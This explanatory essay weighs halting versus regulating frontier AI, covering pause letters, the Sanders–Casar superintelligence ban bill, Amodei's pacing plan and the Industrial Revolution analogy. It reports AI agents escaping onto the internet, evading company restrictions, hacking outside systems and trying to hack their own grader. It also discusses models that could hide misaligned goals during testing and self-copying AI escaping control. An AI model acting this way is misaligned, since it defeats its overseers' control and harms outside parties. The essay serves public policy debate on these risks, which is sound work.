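# Whether to halt AI development or regulate it, and what the Industrial Revolution can teach about the choice

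## What do people mean by halting, pausing, pacing and regulating AI?

A small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, are building the most capable AI systems, and people disagree about what governments should do about them. Some want a law or a treaty to stop that work beyond a certain point. Others want it to continue under rules, and many of them cite Britain's early factories, which Parliament regulated rather than closed when they injured and exhausted their workers. In 2026 the dispute moved from open letters to draft laws. In September two members of the US Congress introduced a bill to ban the most powerful systems, and in November the head of a leading AI company published an outline for a law that would slow their development without stopping it.

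### Frontier models and what people fear from them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Developers start with a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, and have it predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing and computer code. After each round of predictions, software adjusts the numbers to make later predictions slightly better. This stage, called pretraining, can use tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. Developers then train the model on examples of good answers and on tasks scored by people or software. This turns a text predictor into an assistant, or into an agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps and uses other software along the way. Nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line, so developers learn what it can do and what it does wrong largely by testing it.

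The amount of computation used in training matters to the policy debate because outsiders can, in principle, measure it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, argued in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that total training computation was a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold. But a fixed threshold covers more models as AI advances. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the frontier model in March 2023; by September 2026 OpenAI's most capable model was GPT-6 Astra, according to The Indian Express. A limit at GPT-4's level would have affected only a few companies in 2023 but would now cover ordinary commercial products.

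Superintelligence means AI that exceeds human ability across most kinds of thinking. Definitions vary, and in a law the wording decides which systems become illegal. The Future of Life Institute's press release by Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines it as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, the sponsors of the September bill, changed their definition within three weeks. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The bill they introduced covered only systems that exceed human performance across most domains, according to their announcement in the Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.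 Under the earlier wording, a prosecutor could have argued that models already on sale were illegal. Both versions also cover any system able to disempower humanity, however it compares with people on other tasks.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), call the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. In official American usage, "super intelligence" may mean nothing more than AI. Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that on 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write the phrase in place of "artificial intelligence".

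Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces the next, more capable AI. The main worry is that people would have less and less time to test each generation of models before the next arrived. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this process had begun across the industry around the summer of 2026. More than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support work on the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. Asking for these tools is a smaller request than asking for an immediate slowdown. Fist and Khan discuss the letter in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*.

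Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The philosopher Matthew Silk objected in *Should AI Development Be Stopped?* (2023) that warnings of this kind were hopelessly vague. That was fair at the time, but there is now at least a partial example that gives the term a concrete meaning. In July 2026 it emerged that over 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had found their own way onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI had taken nearly two weeks to notice, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The agents attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. Amodei finds the episode alarming but concedes that the economic damage was minimal, so it falls well short of the definition.

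### Four questions that separate the proposals

A halt is a binding stop to developing AI beyond some stated level. A halt that ends on a set date, or when stated conditions hold, is a moratorium or pause. A halt with no end date is a ban, and people usually propose one only for superintelligence. Pacing limits the speed of development so that safety work can keep up. Regulation lets development continue under binding rules on how companies build, test, sell or use AI.

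Advocates do not use these words consistently, so a proposal's label is a poor guide to its content. It helps more to ask what it would stop and for how long, who would have to comply, and what would end the stop.

The best-known call for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute on 22 March of that year. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They did not ask anyone to stop AI research in general or to withdraw products already on the market. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the six months to write shared safety rules. The signatories wanted the pause to include all the key companies and to be verifiable, so that each party could check that the others were complying. If the companies would not agree quickly, governments were to impose a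 moratorium.

Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio signed the letter, which had 31,810 signatures by August 2026. The pause never happened, as MIT Technology Review noted in *Six months on from the pause letter* (2023). Some AI ethics researchers, among them Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, had opposed the letter because they thought it neglected the harm that AI was already doing. Amodei objects for a different reason. He argues that a pause in 2023 would have given people time they could not use, because the models of that period were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about how dangerous models would behave.

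Others at the time wanted far more. Silk recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist, called for states to end the development of powerful AI through an international treaty and to enforce it with airstrikes on data centres if necessary.

The institute's next major appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence of 22 October 2025, has a narrower target and a longer time horizon. Its single sentence, which 134,015 people had signed by August 2026, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. Development of AI short of superintelligence could continue. The statement gives no date and does not specify who would judge whether a consensus exists or which governments or companies would have to act first.

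The statement's signatories disagree about what they signed. One of them, writing in Asia Times, described it as a call for a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause proposed in 2023. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who signed both documents, said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures, as Hardin records. By the definitions above it is a moratorium, because it would end once stated conditions were met. If nobody can meet them, it would in effect be a ban.

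The question of who must comply matters most for pacing. Amodei's plan begins with Anthropic alone, which has agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. The plan then extends to frontier companies in democratic countries, and finally to China and other authoritarian states, to the extent that governments can verify their compliance. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

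| Position | What stops | For how long | Who must comply | What ends the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 (history) | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | All AI laboratories; governments step in if they refuse | The passing of time, with shared safety rules ready by then |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | No date | Not specified | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
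| Sanders and Casar bill, September 2026 | Superintelligence; also, for a time, other advanced AI | Permanent for superintelligence, temporary for the rest | Everyone under US law; the US would seek agreements abroad | For superintelligence, nothing; for the rest, a new federal department with working rules |
| Amodei's pacing, 2026 | Nothing outright; capabilities grow more slowly | Delays between one step and the next | Anthropic by choice; other companies if governments require it | Evidence that a model meets safety thresholds |
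| Ordinary regulation | Unsafe practices and products | As long as the rules stand | Developers, sellers or users, depending on the law | Compliance with the rules |
| No new rules | Nothing | Not applicable | Nobody, beyond existing law and voluntary promises | Not applicable |

The last row is close to the position of the Trump administration. On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promise internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord is not a law, as Business Standard explained in *US AI accord*, and it does not prescribe a single testing method. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

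### Proposals that are both a halt and a regulation

The Sanders and Casar bill fits in two places in the table. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced development. After the pause, companies would need federal approval to deploy an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The approval requirement is ordinary regulation, like the rules governments already apply to medicines and aircraft. Someone could support the approval requirement and reject the ban, or the reverse.

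A regulation can also work as a halt. If a rule forbids a company to train its next model until the current one passes a safety test, a company that keeps failing the test has to stop. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Companies have already interrupted their own work for short periods. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI paused the training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Amodei announced in November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. These were voluntary delays by single firms, so they are not halts in the sense above.

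Many Americans also support both regulation and a conditional halt to superintelligence. In a national poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its 2025 Statement, 73% of Americans wanted robust regulation, and 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. These figures total 137%, so at least 37% of respondents must have held both views. The institute campaigns for one of the answers, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but the overlap is too large for a slanted question to explain.

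### Two other things called a moratorium

In American politics the word "moratorium" also refers to two proposals that a reader could easily mistake for a halt to AI.

One kind of moratorium is a freeze on state AI laws. In 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives passed a ten-year version as part of a budget bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Such a moratorium would stop states from regulating AI while development continued, which is nearly the opposite of what the 2023 letter's signatories wanted.

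The other is a freeze on building data centres, the warehouses of chips in which companies train and run their models. In July 2026 New York became the first state to impose one, which lasts a year and covers sites that use 50 megawatts or more, according to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul cited electricity bills, natural resources and uncertainty for residents, not the danger of the models. Maine's governor had vetoed a similar bill in April. A local freeze may do little to slow AI as a whole, since developers can build elsewhere, and one data-centre operator told Reuters that investment would leave New York. Sanders has tried to connect data centres to the dangers of AI with a U.S. Senate bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026). Introduced in March 2026, it would halt construction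 until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI.

### The comparison with the factories

Historians usually date the British Industrial Revolution from about 1760 to about 1840. During this period, powered machinery moved spinning, and later weaving, from homes and small workshops into factories, where adults and children worked very long hours beside dangerous machines. Parliament responded with the Factory Acts, a series of laws from 1802 onwards that limited child labour and working hours and created factory inspectors.

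People who want AI regulated rather than halted often use this history to argue by analogy. They reason that because two cases are alike in known respects, what held in one will hold in the other. In its simplest form, the argument is as follows.

1. Early factories did grave harm to the people who worked in them.
2. Society passed labour laws and kept the factories.
3. This was the right thing to do.
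4. AI is like the factories in the respects that matter.
5. Therefore society should pass laws for AI and keep developing it.

In conversation, people usually leave unstated the claim that AI is like earlier technologies, and this is the claim that supporters of a halt reject. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue in detail for a similar claim. They class AI with electricity and the internet, expect its economic effects to take decades, and argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology of that kind.

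Supporters of a halt start from different precedents. A footnote in the 2023 letter gives examples of technologies that society had already paused: human cloning, inheritable changes to human genes, eugenics and gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter organisms such as viruses to give them new abilities. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms in their bill with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The choice of precedent largely determines the conclusion. When a factory harms some of its workers, the rest of society can still investigate and pass a law, but the first serious failure with an engineered virus or a nuclear weapon could be too large to correct.

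The analogy is also a much stronger argument against ending AI development altogether than against the 2025 Statement. The Statement's signatories would leave existing AI in use and forbid one further kind, and Parliament's decision to keep the cotton mills does not show that it should have permitted every machine anyone might later invent.

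## What is the case for halting the development of advanced AI?

Supporters of a halt expect companies to build advanced AI before anyone knows how to control it, and they think only a binding stop can reverse that order. Their argument has five premises.

1. AI that exceeds human ability may arrive within years.
2. Nobody knows how to make such AI reliably controllable.
3. A failure of control could be worldwide and permanent.
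4. Competition keeps any one company from stopping alone.
5. A halt would buy time that people could use.

The most uncompromising case for a halt comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the current head of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. Most supporters of a halt claim less, and the argument does not need certainty. Suppose someone sees an even chance that superintelligence arrives soon, an even chance that its developers then fail to control it, and an even chance that the failure is permanent. Multiplied together, these give a one-in-eight chance of catastrophe.

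### How soon could AI exceed human ability?

The most direct evidence comes from companies that now use AI to do their own research. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

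If better AI speeds up AI research, each generation could arrive sooner than the last. One sign of this is the recent fall in pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Under the usual scaling laws, each further reduction in loss takes more computation than the one before, so progress ought to slow. But in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated from OpenAI's data that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

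OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, and nobody can reliably convert a lower loss into an ability to do research, so this result does not mean that OpenAI's models are seven times better at anything in particular. METR's estimate for Anthropic, which measures performance on tasks, is more modest. Del Schlangen reports in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

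Readers have good reasons to discount the companies' figures somewhat. Anthropic relied on ratings from its own models, and both companies gain from appearing to be ahead. The averages also hide large differences between tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks in writing the code that serves models to users. Slow steps limit how much AI can speed up research as a whole. If AI did 26% of the research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

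*The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, makes a more general objection. It argues that benchmark scores reveal little about practical ability, because a machine that passes the bar exam may still be unable to practise law, and that unlimited self-improvement is a confused idea. The point about exams was good when exams were most of the evidence, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures are about work that their researchers needed done. The case for a halt requires only enough improvement to exceed human ability, not unlimited improvement.

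*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) suggests that an AI might decline to build a more capable successor because, like people building AI, it would risk creating something that doesn't share its goals. Whether it goes ahead would depend on the order in which three abilities emerge: improving itself, recognising the danger of a misaligned successor, and aligning that successor. An AI that recognised the danger before it could align a successor would hold back. Salib thinks the safer orders are much more likely than the dangerous ones. But the acceleration that METR measured did not depend on any AI wanting to improve itself. Companies assign the research and train their models to be good at it, so a reluctant AI would have to refuse its developers, who would try to train the reluctance away.

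Overall, there is fairly good evidence that advanced AI may arrive within years, but not for a specific date. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, though a company's target is a weak forecast.

### Why do supporters doubt that anyone could control it?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training rewards a model for its behaviour, and that many different internal goals could produce the same good behaviour during training. They compare training to evolution, which selected human beings for having descendants and produced a species that invented contraception and artificial sweeteners. People acquired tastes that went along with reproduction in their ancestors' environment but stopped doing so when the environment changed. An AI trained to be helpful might likewise acquire goals that coincide with helpfulness only under training conditions. A sufficiently capable model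 would also behave well in tests, whatever its goals, if it knew that its developers would otherwise change it.

Some evidence now comes from real systems. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models under test had reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission, as MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports.

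An optimist can respond that the developers found these failures, stopped them and published them, which is how engineers made aircraft safe. Amodei takes this general view. In a passage quoted by Common Dreams, he writes that he believes "it is possible to build AI safely".

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that all of this practice is on systems too weak to defeat the people testing them. The first system strong enough to do so would be a new case, and the methods would have to work on it the first time. They compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test the probe on the ground for years, but some faults appear only in space, where nobody can repair it.

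The strength of this reply depends on how fast AI abilities grow. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can learn a good deal about the next one from its failures, and the gap between practice and the real case stays small. If AI-led research makes the steps larger, or so frequent that nobody has time to study one model before the next arrives, the probe comparison is apt. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project add that scientists cannot yet reliably determine what dangers a given model will pose. Common Dreams reports their conclusion that approving models case by case would make dangerous work officially acceptable. Amodei's own plan depends on testing models for danger, so unreliable tests are a problem for him too. Neither side has a method shown to work on AI more capable than its developers, and they disagree mainly about whether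 one will be found in time.

### Could a failure be permanent?

In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, published in February 2026, the British peer and former health minister Lord Hunt relied on official warnings. He cited the UK's AI Security Institute, which had written two months earlier of a possible "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems". He also cited the latest International AI Safety Report, whose contributors describe scenarios in which AI operates outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and the head of the security service MI5, who counts autonomous AI that evades human oversight among potential future risks.

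These judgements concern something that has not happened, so the reasoning behind them matters more than the titles of the people who hold them. Software can copy itself, so an AI could run on computers in many countries and keep running when someone unplugs one of them. If it could also earn money, break into networks and persuade people to help, the people trying to switch it off would face an opponent with more of the relevant skills than they have. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know how such an AI would win, but they point out that a person playing a strong chess program can predict that they will lose without being able to predict the program's moves.

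The comparison with chess favours the AI, because chess players start with the same pieces, while an AI would start with whatever people had given it and would need chips and electricity that people supply. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that ability is different from power, and that people can limit how much power they give AI. People can do this, but recent experience does not suggest that they will. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, but between 2024 and 2026 all of them gradually reversed course and sought defence partnerships.

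Other critics doubt the motives of those who give the warnings. President Trump called the claim that AI will take over the world a "hoax". He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Suspicion of chief executives is reasonable, but it is harder to suspect people who gain nothing from their warnings. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could "kill us all in a decade". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed a bill that would freeze much of his employer's work. Speaking for himself, he told the Associated Press that an "existential catastrophe for humanity" was the most likely outcome on the present path. They could still be wrong,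 and many of their colleagues evidently disagree, since they have stayed and kept building.

The premise that a failure would be permanent has the least direct evidence, and that may never change. If a failure would be permanent, nobody can observe one and then act on the lesson. Supporters of a halt therefore have to argue from probabilities, and say how high the probability of such a failure must be to justify a delay.

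### Why doesn't a worried company simply stop?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same, Hunt reports. In September Amodei published his essay in favour of slowing down, and according to WLRN, Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement by employees of frontier companies. Yet all of these companies continue to train more capable models.

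Anthropic's record is the clearest example of competition weakening a safety commitment. From 2023 the company's safety policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards could not keep up with its models' abilities, whatever its rivals did. It dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026. FoxxeLabs' *AI Safety Alliance Fractures as Companies Abandon Safety Commitments Under Competitive Pressure* reports Anthropic's stated reason, which was that pausing while "less careful actors plowed ahead" could make the world less safe. Amodei's remaining promise, to stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, is much weaker because it depends on his own judgement of the whole field.

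On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories object that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cite the abandoned commitment. The Next Web named Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark among the signatories in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), and the organisers counted over 1,000 signatures within a week. Some signatories are accelerationists, who want AI developed faster, so the statement is not a petition for a halt. It is better evidence that people who agree on little else do not trust voluntary restraint, even at the company that talks about safety most.

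Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's lobbying. In a post that Common Dreams reprinted, he urged readers to judge the company by its actions. He says the only federal bill it has supported is an industry draft that would override some state AI laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophic harm is imminent.

OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training in 2026 without being forced to, but only for weeks. A rival can gain little in that time, whereas a company that stopped for two years might never catch up.

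The kind of law needed depends on what each company would do if the others stopped. If Hassabis meant what he said, he would stop too, and he needs only assurance that the others will. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and a credible law could solve it almost by itself. But if each company would secretly carry on to win, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and the law would also need inspectors. The prisoner's dilemma may well be the better description of countries, which is why so much of the debate about a halt concerns verification.

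The argument from competition is strong, but it supports binding rules in general. A limit on the speed of development that applied to every company would remove the pressure to race, just as a halt would. To justify a halt, supporters also need the claims about control and permanence.

### What would people do with the time?

Supporters of a halt want to give researchers time to learn how AI systems form goals and how to detect deception, and to give governments time to build institutions that can enforce safety rules. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that today's researchers would need far longer than a few years to do the technical work. They favour using the halt partly for research on increasing human intelligence, so that more capable people can work on the problem.

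Amodei objected to the pause proposed in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. That was a reason not to pause then, but it favours a pause now if the models of 2026 can already evade their developers' restrictions, since researchers could study that behaviour during a halt that left existing models available. He could reply that safety researchers will always learn more from the next model, but that argument would justify building each new model until one was beyond anyone's control.

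A more serious difficulty is that researchers could still discover more efficient training methods during a halt on training. Suppose they found a way to train a model of a given ability with a tenth of the computation. A law that limited computation would then permit more dangerous models, including some that used to require ten times the limit, and the first company to resume after a moratorium could make a sudden jump in ability. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the law must also forbid this research. *Why a research ban?*, on their If Anyone Builds It website, gives the example of a single 2017 paper that described the algorithm behind today's language models. If another such discovery let people train powerful AI on consumer hardware, enforcement would have to become far more intrusive and would fail sooner.

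They concede that this is very bad news and wish it were otherwise. It is also where a halt would restrict ordinary liberty most, because restricting papers on efficient algorithms means regulating what scientists may publish, while restricting large clusters of chips means regulating a few companies.

Even some sympathetic politicians doubt that a halt will happen. Representative Brad Sherman consulted Soares on a bill to fund research into catastrophic risks. In his office's announcement of the bill, *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, Sherman calls any future pause unlikely. If he is right, it makes sense to do the research now rather than wait for a halt.

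### Reasons that do not depend on extinction

The risk of concentrated power is a reason to halt AI development even for people who find extinction far-fetched. A superintelligence that obeyed its owners perfectly would give them an advantage over every other company and perhaps every other government, so this worry grows if researchers solve the control problem. Casar includes superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans" among the dangers his bill addresses. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He was arguing for going faster, but his claim also gives anyone who doesn't expect to be on the winning side a reason to want a halt.

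The other argument for a halt is that a few companies are taking a risk on behalf of everyone without asking for the public's consent. In his office's release *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders objects to letting "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" make decisions that will reshape the economy, democracy and the future of humanity. The inventors of the steam engine and the telephone did not ask for the public's consent either, but they did not tell people that their products might kill everyone. Several heads of AI companies have said something close to that. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* reports that Amodei told a United Nations security briefing in September that AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it poorly.

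A halt could itself concentrate power, but in the government rather than in companies. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, a conservative critique of the Sanders and Casar bill, takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously but objects that one cabinet department would decide which systems may proceed, and that whichever party held the White House could use those decisions for its own ends. People who worry about powerful companies have reason to worry about this too.

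The arguments from consent and concentrated wealth support a weaker conclusion than the argument from extinction does. The public could still consent later, so its lack of consent supports a moratorium that ends with a democratic decision. Concentrated wealth also has other remedies. In June, according to the Los Angeles Times, Sanders himself proposed a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies to finance a sovereign wealth fund, which would spread the gains without halting development.

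### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would do

Sanders and Casar's bill is the most detailed attempt so far to turn this argument into American law. Its main prohibition is a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people in most domains or could disempower humanity.

A second prohibition, on systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic," received less attention and may matter more. The sponsors define the term as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and list six, including the ability to automate AI research, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Schlangen reports that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, and that the ban would apply to deployment inside the company that built it.

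The pause is separate from both. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that it would apply to AI systems whose training took 10^25 or more operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach that total in about 29 days. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4 took about twice as many operations, so the threshold is lower than the one in the 2023 open letter. The pause would begin at once and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Because it has no fixed end date, a president could prolong it by leaving posts empty or try to shorten it by filling them quickly.

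After the pause, a company that wanted to build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department. The company would have to submit a plan before development and get approval before public release. The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. A board of experts would advise the department.

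Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Schlangen notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, which matters because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. A court could also dissolve a company that broke the law, cancel its charter and permanently end its business, a penalty the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty."

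The sponsors know that a ban in one country would leave the rest of the world free to continue. The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, coordinate with allies and use export controls. The domestic pause would take effect regardless of progress on these measures, and Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to it for that reason. In response, Sanders cites as a precedent the nuclear treaty that Ronald Reagan negotiated with the Soviet Union.

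Several employees of AI companies support the bill. "We shouldn't be playing such games," said Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. Some safety advocates are less enthusiastic. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach", Roll Call reports.

### Would today's best models already be illegal?

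Claude is a good test case because Anthropic has published figures on how much of its research Claude does. The answer differs between parts of the bill.

The main definition uses the phrase "exceeds human cognitive performance" but does not specify which humans are the standard. Claude and its closest rivals do better than most people at a wide range of written tasks, from programming to translation. Compared with an average adult, a frontier model may well be ahead in most domains that involve only text, and a prosecutor could argue that it is already superintelligent. But it does not outperform specialists in each field. OpenAI's agents, for example, still fail at more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The sponsors presumably have a standard closer to the specialist in mind, since they describe superintelligence as something Congress can still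 prevent, but a court would have to go by the ambiguous wording.

No current model is close to being able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is the other half of the definition. The agents that escaped their restrictions in 2026 did limited damage, and their developers regained control.

The list of precursor traits gives a different result. The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had begun to improve about twice as fast, with most of the increase due to AI. If the old rate was 1 and the new rate is 2, AI accounts for more than half of the added 1, so the rate without it would have been below 1.5. That means AI makes progress at least a third faster, and at most twice as fast. Whether this counts as "greatly" is open to dispute. But as Schlangen points out, the word "automate" has no such qualifier,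 and the sponsors said in their announcement that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". They also said that models can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers, which is another trait on the list.

The more natural reading of "automate" includes leading a quarter of the research under supervision. On that reading, Anthropic would break the law by possessing Claude, and so would OpenAI by possessing its best models. The bill would then halt today's frontier models as well as superintelligence, and the halt would be permanent unless developers could remove the traits. A defender of the bill could say that such work is assistance and that "automate" should mean doing the whole job. That reading is possible but hard to reconcile with the sponsors' own description. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and has spoken warmly of medical breakthroughs.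 Less capable systems could continue, but some of the models that researchers would most like to use could not.

Reason is a libertarian magazine with little sympathy for new federal departments, but on this point its critic relies on the bill's wording and the sponsors' statements. Congress could also fix the problem by banning the traits only above a measured level, or by letting the department license models that have them.

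The bill had little chance in the Congress that received it. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027, though President Trump could still veto their bills. Casar now wants a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, which he thinks some Republicans might support. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the existing bill, where the term appears once and has no definition. The ban will need a definition that separates a model that helps a researcher fix code from a system that runs the research itself. By Anthropic's own figures, Claude is somewhere between the two.

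## What is the case for regulating AI while development goes on?

Many people who want regulation agree with supporters of a halt that advanced AI is dangerous. The two groups disagree about where the danger comes from and what would happen if careful companies stopped work. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the case for regulation in three essays between June and November 2026. He argues, roughly, that AI will bring very large benefits and that how much harm it does depends on how people build it. He thinks people can learn to build it safely only by studying capable models, and that if careful developers stop, careless companies or authoritarian governments will take the lead. He also argues that binding rules can reduce the risk enough to make it worth going on.

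### How much of the risk can developers control?

In his September essay, Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he recalls that his father died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it. Such a forecast from the head of an AI company deserves skepticism, but even a tenth of the predicted benefit would be enormous. The prospect of these cures is a reason not to halt development only to the extent that they need AI more capable than the halt would allow. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, for example, would let medical researchers keep today's models and build better ones.

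A larger part of the argument is that the risk depends on how people build AI. In the November essay, Amodei rejects the idea that developing AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. Whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon depends on its safeguards and how its developers test them. Whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices.

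Most supporters of a halt would agree that carelessness makes AI more dangerous, but they doubt that care is enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, who covers AI in the newsletter thezvi, calls Amodei's view the "operational excellence" theory of alignment. Alignment means making an AI system's goals match its developers' intentions. Mowshowitz accepts the theory for today's systems, where safeguards solve most of the practical problems, but finds no explanation of why Amodei expects it to hold for much more capable ones. The criticism is fair. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* notes that Amodei himself has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. Better choices would have to lower that chance a long way to make it "very small".

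### What would people do with the extra time?

Amodei judges any slowdown by what people would do with the extra time. He thinks they had no good use for it in 2023, because studying alignment in models that weak would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

His answer for 2026 is different because researchers can learn more from today's models, which Amodei calls an almost endless gold mine of insight into how to build AI well and what goes wrong when people don't. For example, the OpenAI agents that escaped their restrictions in the summer tried to hack the system that graded their work, and some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. Nobody could have studied this behaviour in GPT-4. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of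 hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

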